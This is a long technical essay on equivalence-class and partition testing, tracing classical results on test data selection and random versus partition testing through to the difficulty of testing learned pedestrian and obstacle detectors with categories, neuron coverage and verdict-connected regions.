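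Classes based on code paths can miss a rule the programmer forgot, because the code has no path for it. If the programmer had left out the half-power rule and given full power up to 130, speeds of 60 and 125 would share a path. A test at 60 would pass, and the code would give the tester no reason to try 125.

Some inputs can fail while others succeed, even when they follow the same path through the code. Suppose a function squares the speed and stores the result in an unsigned 16-bit variable, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. The result is right for 255, whose square is 65,025, but wrong for 256, whose square is 65,536. Cantone's conclusion that the choice of input makes no difference to the test result is therefore too strong, though it often holds for simple branching code.

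### Classes computed from a compiled program

Engineers sometimes have to test old software whose specification is missing or out of date. De Luca, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) derive the equivalence classes for such software from the compiled program in *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing*. They use the compiled program because the same source files can produce many different programs, depending on the build settings.

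Their tool uses symbolic execution, which analyses the program with a symbol in place of a number. For the limiter, the symbol s would represent the speed. When the program checks whether s is less than 120, the tool follows both outcomes and records the condition for each. It continues until every path has ended, and a solver discards paths whose conditions contradict each other. The tool then merges all paths that have the same observable effect, such as the same returned value.

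One example is a function from automotive firmware that reads a 16-bit number and writes 1, 2 or 3. In decimal notation, the tool found these classes:

| Input | Output | Inputs in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,345 to 65,535 | 1 | 64,191 |
| 540 to 688 | 2 | 149 |
| 0 to 539 and 689 to 1,344 | 3 | 1,196 |

Only about one input in 440 belongs to the middle class, so a tester without documentation would have trouble finding it by trial and error. The analysis shows the class and its exact boundaries immediately.

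The last row combines two separate ranges because their outputs are the same. Cantone's relation would put them in separate classes, since the program reaches that output by a different path for each. A tester who takes one input from the merged class leaves one of its two ranges untested. The classes are coarser still in another example, a function that returns the position of the first 1 in an eight-digit binary number. The tool puts all 255 inputs that contain a 1 into one class, although they produce eight different answers. A single test with the input 1 would pass even if the function gave the wrong position for 128.

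The tool treats arithmetic overflow as a separate case, so it would catch an overflow in the squared speed. It follows loops for at most 1,024 iterations, so it can miss rare behaviour that appears only after that. It also handles only functions that calculate, not those that depend on timing or communicate directly with hardware.

De Luca and colleagues tried the tool on 27 functions with an average of 31 lines each, and it produced 138 classes, about five per function. (They also report an average of 21, which doesn't fit these totals.) Twelve engineers at the chip maker Micron worked out classes by hand and then compared them with the tool's. None disagreed that the tool's classes matched the expected behaviour, and ten said they understood the functions better than with manual analysis alone. Six said that information about boundary conditions was missing.

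The readable summaries, which a language model writes from the computed conditions, can also be wrong about boundaries. In the example with three outputs, the summary places the value 1,344 in two classes, although the computed conditions put it only in the last. A tester who relied on the summary for boundary values could expect the wrong output. The study measured the engineers' opinions and did not test whether the classes helped anyone find more faults.

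Classes computed from a program describe what the program does, including its mistakes. For the faulty limiter, the tool would report half power from 120 to 129 and no power from 130. An engineer who accepted these classes as the expected behaviour would approve the fault. An engineer can detect the mistake only by comparing the classes with a specification, or at least with a clear idea of what the function is for.

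### Classes that fail everywhere or nowhere

One test per class would be enough if the program were either right for every input in the class or wrong for every input in it, because a passed test would then prove the program right for the whole class. *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) laid the groundwork for this idea by examining when a rule for choosing tests allows a tester to conclude from one successful set of tests that a program has no faults.

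Their answer uses two properties. A rule for choosing tests is reliable if either all the sets of tests it permits pass or all fail. It is valid if at least one permitted set reveals a fault whenever the program has one. The rule "take one speed from each range" is valid for the faulty limiter, because it permits 60, 130 and 200, which reveals the fault. It is not reliable, because it also permits 60, 125 and 200, which misses the fault. If a rule has both properties, passing any one set of tests it permits proves the program correct.

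Weyuker and Ostrand, in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980), pointed out that testers can hardly ever know whether a rule has these properties, because that depends on which faults the program contains and can change when a programmer repairs one. They assessed individual classes instead of the rule, and called a class "revealing" if one wrong result in it implies that all its results are wrong. Since testers usually can't guarantee this for every possible fault, they recommended classes that are revealing for the faults a tester considers likely.

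They also suggested combining the classes from the specification with those from the program's paths. The specification divides the limiter's inputs after 119 and after 130. The faulty program divides them after 119 and after 129. Using all of these dividing lines gives four classes:

- 0 to 119, where both give full power;
- 120 to 129, where both give half power;
- 130 alone, where the specification requires half power and the program gives none;
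- 131 to 250, where both give none.

The inputs in each class now either all fail or all pass, so testing one input from each class is certain to find the fault. This also explains why testing boundary values works so well. When a programmer puts a dividing line slightly in the wrong place, the inputs that fail lie between the intended line and the actual one, so a test right at the boundary hits one of them.

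The combination does not guarantee revealing classes in general. The function that squares the speed has one rule and one path, so combining them does not divide the inputs at 256. The tester has to know about overflow and add that division.

### Is dividing the inputs better than choosing at random?

If classes are not perfectly revealing, picking inputs at random might work just as well. In *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* (1991), Weyuker and Jeng compared random testing with partition testing, which takes at least one test from every class. They found that partition testing can be better, equally good, or worse, depending on how the failing inputs are spread over the classes.

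A small example shows all three outcomes. A program has 1,000 possible inputs, 10 of which fail, and the tester can afford two tests. A random test passes with probability 0.99, so two independent ones find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. If the tester instead makes two classes and takes one test from each, the result depends on where the dividing line falls:

| How the tester chooses two inputs | Chance of finding a failure |
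|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.0199 |
| One class holds exactly the 10 failing inputs | 1 |
| One class is a single correct input, the other holds the remaining 999 | 0.0100 |
| Two classes of 500, with all 10 failures in one | 0.0200 |
| Two classes of 500, with five failures in each | 0.0199 |

In the best case, the tester has already put the failing inputs in a class of their own, so a test from that class is certain to find a failure. In the worst case, one of the two tests is spent on an input that works, and the other has a 10 in 999 chance of finding a failure. Dividing the inputs in half without knowing anything about the failures hardly changes the chance of finding one compared with choosing both tests at random.

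However, testing by halves is never worse than random testing. Weyuker and Jeng proved this for classes of equal size with equal numbers of tests. Chen and Yu's *On the Relationship Between Partition and Random Testing* (1994) extended the result to classes of any size, provided testers sample each class in proportion to its size.

The proof is short. Suppose there are n tests in total and class i contains a share wᵢ of all inputs, so it receives n × wᵢ tests. If a share θᵢ of the inputs in that class fail, the probability that every test passes is

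(1 − θ₁)^(n w₁) × (1 − θ₂)^(n w₂) × …

With proportional sampling, the probability that all n tests pass is the weighted geometric mean of the classes' pass rates, raised to the power n. With random testing, it is the weighted arithmetic mean of the same pass rates, raised to the same power. A geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so proportional sampling is never more likely than random testing to miss all the failures. The two are equally likely to miss them only if every class has the same failure rate.

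Despite this guarantee, proportional sampling is usually only slightly better than random testing. Suppose the 1,000 inputs form classes of 800 and 200, and the tester can run ten tests. Random testing has a 9.56 per cent chance of finding a failure. Proportional sampling, with eight tests in the large class and two in the small one, raises this to 9.57 per cent if all the failures are in the large class and 9.75 per cent if they are all in the small one.

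Giving each class five tests is riskier. The chance of finding a failure rises to 22.6 per cent if the failures are all in the small class but falls to 6.1 per cent if they are all in the large one. Testing the small class more heavily makes sense when the tester has good reason to suspect it, but it lowers the chance of finding a failure if that suspicion is wrong.

Testing one input per class usually samples inputs very unequally. In the speed limiter, the middle class has 11 inputs and each of the others has 120, so each middle input is about 11 times as likely to be tested as any input outside that class. With the mistake at 130, three random tests have a 1.2 per cent chance of finding the fault, one random input from each class has a 9.1 per cent chance, and boundary values always find it. If the program failed only at 60 km/h instead, one random input from each class would have a 0.8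 per cent chance of finding the fault, lower than the 1.2 per cent for three random tests, and boundary values would miss it.

Equivalence-class testing therefore works for ordinary software mainly because engineers know a lot about where failures are likely to lie. Dividing the inputs adds very little by itself. Programmers confuse "less than" with "at most", forget a case, or choose a variable type that is too small, and these mistakes usually cause failures at inputs that testers can find with the help of the specification or the code. A fault only at 60 km/h would be odd, because a programmer is unlikely to write a special rule for that speed by accident. It is much less clear whether engineers can find similarly informative dividing lines for a pedestrian detector.

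### What does a clean result prove?

Hamlet and Taylor were more critical of the method in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). They varied the assumptions of earlier simulations by Duran and Ntafos, in which random testing had found failures almost as often as partition testing. Partition testing was clearly better only when testers drew the classes narrowly around expected faults and inputs from those classes had a good chance of causing failures.

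Hamlet and Taylor also separated two purposes that testers often combine: finding faults and estimating how reliable the finished program will be. Well-chosen classes help testers look where faults are likely. Estimating reliability requires evidence about the inputs the program will receive in service, and they thought partition testing, as people usually practise it, had little value for that purpose.

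Suppose a component passes 100 tests, one from each of 100 classes. If the component fails on either all or none of the inputs in each class, and the classes cover all inputs, the component is correct. Without the all-or-none assumption, the tester knows only that the component passed 100 tests. If the tester had drawn those tests at random according to the operational profile (the probability with which each kind of input occurs in real use), they would support a claim at 95 per cent confidence that the component fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of inputs. One test per class does not follow the operational profile, so it doesn't directly support even this claim.

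## Can driving situations be divided into equivalence classes?

Researchers disagree about whether testers can use equivalence classes on a learned component. Salay and colleagues assessed which of the 34 methods that ISO 26262 specifies for single software units would work on a trained model. They counted boundary-value analysis and most other black-box methods as directly applicable, because a tester who looks only at inputs and outputs doesn't need to know how developers produced the component. Morikawa and Matsubara concluded that testers cannot apply equivalence classes or boundary values to learned components.

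Anyone can sort pictures of pedestrians into groups and run the detector on one picture from each, so Salay and colleagues are right that the tests can be run. Morikawa and Matsubara question what passing them would prove, because without a specification, any tests derived from the requirements are incomplete. The speed limiter's rule changes between 130 and 131 km/h, but no document defines the boundary between pictures of people and pictures of other things, so a tester can't choose the nearest picture on each side.

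Some requirements for a pedestrian detector contain numbers, such as the distance at which it must find a person. If that distance is 40 metres, a tester can try 39 and 41. But no programmer wrote the number 40 into the network, so there is little reason to expect its errors to cluster around that distance.

Morikawa and Matsubara suggest one way to return to the older method, though they leave the details to future work. An algorithm called CORELS learns a short list of if-then rules from data. Engineers could treat that list as a provisional specification and derive classes from it. CORELS is designed for categorical data, so someone would still have to decide which categories describe a picture.

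### Classes based on weather, light and road

Engineers usually divide driving situations into categories that people already use, such as weather, time of day, road type and object type. The standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing an operational design domain. According to *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), such taxonomies are trees with general concepts at the top and more specific features below, and engineers generate test scenarios from descriptions of the domain. A class is then a combination such as "night, rain, city street, pedestrian crossing".

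ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on the safety and cybersecurity of automated driving, mentions equivalence classes as a way to avoid excessive testing. In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) object that the report neither defines the classes mathematically nor offers the guarantees of the classical method. They add that the languages engineers use to write driving scenarios divide the inputs neatly, but don't ensure that a component behaves similarly on all the inputs in one division.

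More detailed descriptions help only up to a point. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation and proposes that tests instead cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. It calls trees too simple for a complex domain and suggests ontologies, which also describe how concepts relate. Ontologies allow finer classes, but these are still limited to things that people notice and can name.

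### Believed equivalence

Cheng and Yan replace the missing guarantee with a weaker property that testers can check. They start with a component f, a set of categories, and an evaluation function v that gives a verdict on each input and output, such as "right" or "wrong". Each input has exactly one value in each category. The component demonstrates "believed equivalence" on a set of tests if, for any two tests x and y in the set,

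x and y have the same value in every category ⇒ v(x, f(x)) = v(y, f(y))

In their example, the categories are the time (day or night) and whether there is a vehicle ahead. These give four classes for nine test pictures, and all the pictures in a class must receive the same verdict.

A class with only one test, or none, can't violate this condition. A class also satisfies it if the component passes every test or fails every test. Believed equivalence therefore means only that the available tests have not yet contradicted the experts' belief that the inputs in each class belong together, and it does not show whether the component is good.

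A new test is consistent if its verdict agrees with those of all earlier tests in the same class. If it is inconsistent, engineers have to decide what is at fault. If they blame the component, they change it until the verdicts agree. For a network this usually means retraining and repeating the old tests. If they decide that the component works as intended, the classes are too coarse, and they can refine them in two ways:

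- They can cut one value of a category in two. Cheng and Yan call a cut effective if it separates the new test from the earlier ones that contradict it.
- They can add a category in which all the old tests have one value and the new test has the other. By construction, this always removes the inconsistency.

The second method can keep the classes consistent indefinitely even if they predict nothing, because an engineer could add a category called "resembles this picture" after every failure. To avoid classes that contain a single point, Cheng and Yan describe optional conditions for cuts in numerical inputs. Each cut should keep some distance from the known tests, and inputs close to the new test should receive the same verdict.

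### A white trailer in the snow

Suppose a vehicle detector passes every test in the class "sunny, straight road, vehicle ahead" but then misses a white trailer on a snow-covered road. The experts who defined the classes had considered the weather, but not snow that remains on the ground on a sunny day. Cheng and Yan would add a category for snow and split "vehicle ahead" into white vehicles and vehicles of other colours.

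Adding only a snow category would separate the trailer from the old tests if none of them showed snow, and adding only vehicle colour would do so if none showed a white vehicle. But later tests might show that either class is too broad. With only the snow category, the trailer would share a class with a black car on snow that the detector finds easily. With only colour, it would share a class with a white van on dark asphalt that the detector also finds easily. The detector fails when the vehicle's colour matches the background, so the engineers need both categories.

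The original class has now become four. If the old tests included no snow, they cover at most two of the new classes, and the trailer covers a third. Nobody has tested a dark vehicle on snow, so the maker can no longer claim to have tested every class. The same could happen with a pedestrian detector and a person in a white coat.

### Trials on lane keeping and cruise control

Cheng and Yan automated the cuts and tried them on two functions that take a few numbers as input instead of pictures. The first was a small lane-keeping network that uses six inputs to choose a steering angle. It reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on an example dataset from the software company MathWorks. The verdict on each test was whether the network steered strong left, left, straight, right or strong right. Each input began as a single interval. Whenever two tests in the same class had different verdicts, the program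 looked for an interval to cut, always going through the inputs in the same order.

| Input | Intervals after 1,000 tests | After 40,000 | After 80,000 | After 1,000, in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral velocity | 28 | 39 | 41 | 1 |
| Yaw rate | 14 | 21 | 22 | 3 |
| Lateral deviation | 13 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Relative yaw angle | 5 | 13 | 15 | 12 |
| Previous steering angle | 2 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
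| Measured disturbance | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Resulting classes | 50,960 | 6.9 million | 11.7 million | 15,552 |

The last row is the product of the rows above it. Cheng and Yan point out that cuts became rarer after 40,000 tests, since most new tests agreed with earlier ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because after 80,000 tests more than 99 per cent of the classes contained no test, and a new test that lands in an empty class is automatically consistent. The classes also depend on the search order. When the program went through the inputs in reverse, lateral velocity had one interval after 1,000 tests instead of 28.

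Even a perfect controller would need many cuts, because the point at which "straight" should become "left" depends on several inputs together and each cut divides only one of them. The large number of classes therefore does not mean that the network steers badly. In the cruise-control trial, three inputs varied, and 10,000 tests produced 307, 70 and 5 intervals, or 107,450 classes, about ten for every test. A camera picture has millions of input values, so cutting them one at a time is impractical, and engineers have to use labels such as "snow" instead.

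### How many combinations need a test?

The number of label combinations also grows exponentially with the number of categories. Cheng and Yan expect a realistic description to reach 50 categories easily. If each has only two values, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Testing each combination once, at a thousand tests a second, would take over 35,000 years.

In its simplest form, combinatorial testing only requires the tests to cover every combination of values for every pair of categories. Fifty categories form 1,225 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, so 4,900 tests are always enough. If a category is added after a failure, Cheng and Yan's formula gives at most 200 further tests.

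Nine tests can be enough for pair coverage if every combination is physically possible. In the first test, all 50 categories take their first value. Each category then takes its second value in a different set of five tests from the remaining eight, and there are 56 such sets. Any two of these sets share at least two tests, and each contains a test that the other lacks, so every pair of categories goes through all four combinations of values. Pair coverage is therefore a weak requirement, since few people would trust a pedestrian detector after nine pictures.

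Pair coverage can also miss any failure that needs three conditions. These four tests cover every pair of values for clothing, light and weather:

| Clothing | Light | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Pale | Day | Dry |
| Dark | Night | Dry |
| Dark | Day | Rain |
| Pale | Night | Rain |

None of the four tests shows a person in dark clothing on a rainy night, so a detector that fails only in that situation would pass them all. Covering every group of three categories would catch this failure. For 50 categories, this takes at most 156,800 tests, but it can still miss failures that occur only when four conditions combine.

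Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use this kind of coverage to decide which test pictures to collect. A tool finds missing combinations of labels and suggests pictures to fill the gaps. It may suggest unlikely scenes, such as a sunny one with snow and a rainbow, so engineers have to filter the suggestions by how likely they are and how hard the pictures are to obtain. Sahu and Carlan consider new pictures useful if measured performance falls, as it did for a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but not to estimate a failure rate.

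### How much do errors vary within a class?

All these counts assume that one test can represent every situation with the same combination of labels. But a network can give different results for two pictures that people would describe in the same words. If the detector accepts scores above 0.50, it finds a pedestrian who scores 0.52 and misses one who scores 0.48. A slight change in posture or background can make that difference without changing any label.

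A detector can find a pedestrian in one video frame and miss the same pedestrian in the next, a fraction of a second later, although the person is still visible. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video, calls this "detector flicker". The causes include motion blur and small changes in light, size or occlusion. Tracking software can bridge a short gap by predicting where the pedestrian has moved, so the car may still brake. But the detector passes on one frame and fails on the other, even though the weather, road and pedestrian are the same in both.

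Differences between pedestrians are more serious because tracking can't help if the detector never finds the person. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) kept the simulated weather fixed for 25 runs and varied the pedestrian type, clothing, crossing direction and location. Detection was unreliable for both adults and children. In further experiments that changed one factor at a time, the detector systematically failed on children and missed pedestrians when the brightness of their clothing changed. The fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, so the results show which factors matter but don't give dependable error rates.

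*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) measured such differences for several pedestrian detectors. Miss rates were higher when something hid part of the body, on average by about 21 percentage points for joints in the lower body, 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. The detectors also missed pedestrians more often when they stood with their legs together or appeared side-on. Both cases are very important for driving, since people often stand still before they cross and appear side-on as they do. Categories based only on weather, light and road would put all these people in the same class.

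A detector can find some objects and miss others even in a single picture. In a night scene from *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the detector finds a nearby vehicle but misses several pedestrians and buses.

Human categories may not even rank driving situations correctly by difficulty. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports miss ratios for traffic signs over 221,068 sequences, or more than 2,500 hours of driving. The ratio was 0.27 per cent in heavy snow and 0.52 per cent in clear weather. Daytime was the worst lighting condition, at 0.67 per cent, and the ratio on motorways was higher still, at 1.16 per cent. The paper suggests that signs are harder to pick out in daytime because bright light reveals detailed backgrounds, and that cars drive faster, which leaves less time to see each sign.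 If so, the "clear" category partly reflects higher driving speed.

The same problem affects smaller comparisons. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested traffic-sign recognition on four videos. Signs appeared in 71 per cent of the frames in dense traffic, 21 per cent in rain and 13 per cent on dark country roads, so the videos differed in much more than light and weather.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested YOLOv8x, a general object detector, on whole classes of weather. They left its weights unchanged and set the score threshold so that it would miss on average no more than 20 per cent of the objects in a picture. On 889 pictures of bad weather, the detector with a single threshold missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog. On a larger set of driving pictures, with a threshold set on clear days, it missed 28 to 36 per cent at night.

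With a separate threshold for each kind of bad weather, the detector missed about 19 per cent of objects in every class. This was within the 20 per cent limit, but each class still contained both objects that the detector found and objects that it missed. Keeping to the limit produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per picture in bad weather, and between 43 and 117 at night. When Taylor and colleagues weighted misses and false alarms and added them up, using separate thresholds for each kind of weather changed the total by no more than 3 per cent compared with a single threshold. Knowing the weather evidently did little to help them judge which detections to trust. Their figures cover vehicles and two-wheelers as well as pedestrians, so they are not miss rates for pedestrians alone.

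Distance is a more precise category than weather, but it has the same weakness. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) divided the cars reported by lidar detectors into near and far. Among the detections the software accepted, the share that were wrong grew with distance even within the near class, so moving the boundary would not have made the class uniform.

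### Treating each class as a stratum

A maker can keep the classes if it gives up the idea that one test stands for all the rest. It can treat each class as a stratum, which in statistics is a group with its own estimated rate, and then combine the rates:

overall miss rate = sum over all classes of (share of encounters in the class × miss rate in the class)

Suppose the detector misses 0.5 per cent of pedestrians by day, 1 per cent on dry nights and 6 per cent on wet nights. If 70 per cent of encounters with pedestrians happen by day, 20 per cent on dry nights and 10 per cent on wet nights, the overall miss rate is 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.60, or 1.15 per cent. In a rainier city where the shares are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, it rises to 1.7 per cent. The maker can calculate this from weather records without testing the detector again.

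*CUBICS* builds a framework on this idea and adds a measure of how much is still unknown in each situation. For a verdict of safe or unsafe, that uncertainty is 2 / (n + 2) after n observations. With 96 successes and 2 failures, the belief that the component is safe is 0.96, the belief that it is unsafe is 0.02, and the remaining 0.02 is uncertainty. A situation with no observations has an uncertainty of 1, so gaps in the evidence stay visible. If the car can't determine with certainty whether it is raining, the method divides each observation between the wet and dry situations in proportion to how likely each is. This matters in practice because Taylor and colleagues could not reliably detect fog in camera pictures.

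The framework assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, but the experiments on clothing and posture give good reason to doubt this. Even if the assumption is false, the average failure rate for a class can be correct as long as the mixture within the class stays the same. Suppose 5 per cent of the pedestrians on wet nights are children, and the detector misses 44 per cent of the children and 4 per cent of the adults. The average miss rate is then the 6 per cent in the example. If the car moves to a district where 15 per cent are children, the miss rate rises to 10 per cent, although neither the weather nor the network has changed. Engineers can solve this by making children a separate class, but only if they know that the detector has trouble with them.

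The sample size for each class follows from a counterpart of the zero-incident formula that counts independent recordings instead of hours. According to Patel and Jung, showing that the error rate is below a limit α, with an accepted probability δ of a wrong conclusion, takes at least this many recordings without an error:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ at 5 per cent, the requirements grow quickly with the number of classes. Three two-valued categories make eight classes, and ten such categories make 1,024.

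| Limit on the error rate | Recordings per class | For 8 classes | For 1,024 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 232 | 29,696 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,392 | 306,176 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 23,960 | 3,066,880 |

These numbers are minimums, and any error raises them. If a safety case relies on all the classes at once, δ must also be divided among them. For eight classes and a 1 per cent limit, this raises the requirement from 299 to 505 recordings per class. To choose a threshold for a class as well as test it, Patel and Jung require 299 recordings for the choice and another 368 for the test. Detectors that miss several per cent of pedestrians can't produce error-free samples of this size. Measuring a miss rate of 5 per cent to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent encounters per class.

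Most of the pictures in existing datasets are not independent. The validation part of nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, has 6,019 annotated frames, but they come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, each with about 40 frames of largely the same objects on the same road. Patel and Jung checked 240 times whether a threshold chosen under one condition still kept false detections below a limit under another. They obtained a definite answer in 168 cases when they counted frames, but in only 5 when they counted whole recordings, as the dependence between frames requires. Only 24 of the scenes showed rain in daylight. Even if the detector had made no errors in any of them, this would have established only that its error rate in rain was below about 12 per cent.

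A large carmaker could collect much more. At 20 seconds each, 306,176 recordings amount to about 1,700 hours, less than the traffic-sign study used, though each recording would have to come from a separate drive and someone would have to label it. The carmaker can record rare conditions more often than they occur and correct for this with the weights. But the ten categories have to include everything that strongly affects the detector, and each further two-valued category doubles the number of recordings. Adding posture, viewing angle and whether the legs are hidden would raise the total for a 1 per cent limit to about 2.4 million.

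## Can equivalence classes be computed from the network itself?

People chose categories such as weather, light and posture, and a network may group pictures differently. Some researchers have therefore tried to derive the classes from the network. Cantone's rule for ordinary software groups inputs by their path through the code. It doesn't work here because a network runs the same instructions on every picture. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute all the code of every network studied.

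The nearest thing to a path in a neural network is the pattern of active neurons. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and in the most common design, called ReLU, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two pictures that activate the same neurons go through the same arithmetic, so these patterns sort pictures into classes that don't overlap. But a layer of only 128 neurons allows up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is far too many to test. Pictures with the same pattern can also get different results, because their final scores can fall on opposite sides of the detection threshold.

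### Neuron coverage

Researchers usually count neurons one at a time instead. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as a variant of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. In *DeepXplore*, ten random inputs activated at most 34 per cent of any network's neurons, which the paper treats as evidence that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of testing better than code coverage does. The paper's search tool looks for inputs that activate new neurons and on which several networks disagree. When networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the input first.

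*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes DeepGauge, a set of later, more detailed criteria. One criterion divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range, and a third counts the neurons that have been among the most active in their layer.

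None of these criteria defines equivalence classes. A picture activates many neurons at once, so the groups of pictures that activate each neuron overlap, and there is no reason why all the pictures in a group should succeed or fail together. Two tests can also be enough for full coverage, if one activates half the neurons and the other activates the rest.

High coverage has proved a poor guide to errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many sets of test inputs with the number of faults each set revealed. For two of the networks tested, one of the more elaborate criteria was positively correlated with faults in only three of 30 configurations, and the study concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* reached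 a similar conclusion about robustness, a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes slightly.

Neuron coverage may still lead testers to errors they would otherwise miss, even though a high score does not show that few errors remain. Earlier work had found that coverage-driven testing uncovers defects less effectively than gradient-based methods, which calculate how to alter each pixel to push the network towards an error. But *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had uncovered.

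*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) applied the idea to a component much like the pedestrian detector. The researchers altered pictures and counted an alteration as a bug if it reduced the detector's accuracy by more than a set amount. In some trials they also required the altered picture to raise neuron coverage. They found no evidence that this condition helped make the detector more robust.

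### Small neighbourhoods with one correct answer

A second approach is based on the correct answer rather than the network's behaviour. A picture of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian after a very slight change. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) develops the method further. Once a person has labelled one picture in a cell, a computer can generate thousands of variants and check the network's answers without more labelling.

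The network may be right about some pictures in a cell and wrong about others. The method allows for this by estimating the share of wrong answers in each cell and weighting it by how often the cell occurs in use:

probability of a wrong answer = sum over all cells of (probability that an input falls in the cell × share of the cell that the network gets wrong)

If one picture in 1,000 falls in a certain cell and the network gets 2 per cent of the pictures in that cell wrong, the cell adds 2 in 100,000 to the total error rate. The calculation is the same as for strata based on weather or light, but the cells are much finer. A change of posture or clothing puts a picture in a different cell even if nobody has thought of either as a category.

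The sum is practical when a component has only a few inputs. Two inputs, each cut into 100 steps, give 10,000 cells. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and cutting each in two gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. A colour picture with a million pixels has three million inputs, so the same cut gives more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells.

Engineers can restrict the calculation to neighbourhoods of recorded pictures, but they then have to estimate how often traffic produces a picture in each neighbourhood. Two photographs of the same street taken a second apart can differ in almost every pixel, so nearly every new picture will fall outside all the neighbourhoods. Compressing each picture into a short list of numbers makes the frequencies easier to estimate, but which pictures count as close then depends on the compression.

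The variants also cover only small changes. If a woman turns side-on to the camera, hundreds or thousands of pixels change a great deal, so the new picture is not one of the old one's variants. A detector could be right about every variant of every recorded picture and still miss her.

### Pictures joined by an unchanging verdict

A group at the University of Bremen defines the classes by the network's output. The group applies this method to obstacle detection for driverless freight trains on ordinary European lines, where people and vehicles can get onto the track. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposed the method, and *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) revised it later that year.

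The method treats a picture as a point whose coordinates are the brightness values of its pixels, so changing the picture gradually moves the point along a path. Two pictures that the network classifies as "car on the track" belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without the verdict changing along the way. If every path between them passes through pictures that the network classifies differently, they belong to different classes, although the network gives both the same verdict. The classes are like separate lakes in a landscape where water represents the pictures classified as "car on the track" and land represents all others.

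This is an equivalence relation because a route from picture a to picture b and a route from b to c together make a route from a to c.

*A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024), a later paper on the underlying mathematics, uses a stricter definition, in which pictures belong to the same equivalence class only if the network assigns them to the same category with the same probability. It also alters a picture of a handwritten digit in directions that change the network's output, until the network classifies it as a 9.

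Nobody can map every connected region of pictures that get the same verdict from the network, so Peleska and colleagues wrote a program that sorts the training pictures into classes one at a time. If the verdict stays the same along a straight line from a new picture to one already in a class, the program adds the new picture to that class. Otherwise, it starts a new class. The program may split one region into two classes if only a curved path connects its parts. Peleska and colleagues accept this because extra classes increase the number of tests but don't affect the error estimate.

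A more serious difficulty is that the verdict may stay the same along a route between two pictures and still be wrong for part of it. The network gives the verdict "no obstacle" both to a picture of clear track and to a picture of a person it has missed, and a route may connect the two without any change in output. The geometry therefore can't separate correct answers from misses. Peleska and colleagues separate them with human labels, putting pictures with the verdict "no obstacle" and the label "obstacle" in groups of their own, so the program can set up a class of misses only after someone has photographed and labelled an obstacle that the network misses.

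### A trial on handwritten digits

No public collection of railway obstacle pictures existed in 2023, so Peleska and colleagues tried the program on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stood for three kinds of obstacle, and 3 to 9 for clear track. They trained a small network that classified 98.99 per cent of the validation pictures correctly.

The program sorted the training pictures into just five classes: one for the digit 0, two for 1, one for 2, and one for nearly everything from 3 to 9. That last class contains seven different digits in thousands of people's handwriting, so one picture could hardly represent them all.

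| Pictures | Number | Obstacles classified as clear track | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60,000 | 6 | 0.01% |
| New | 10,000 | 52 | 0.52% |

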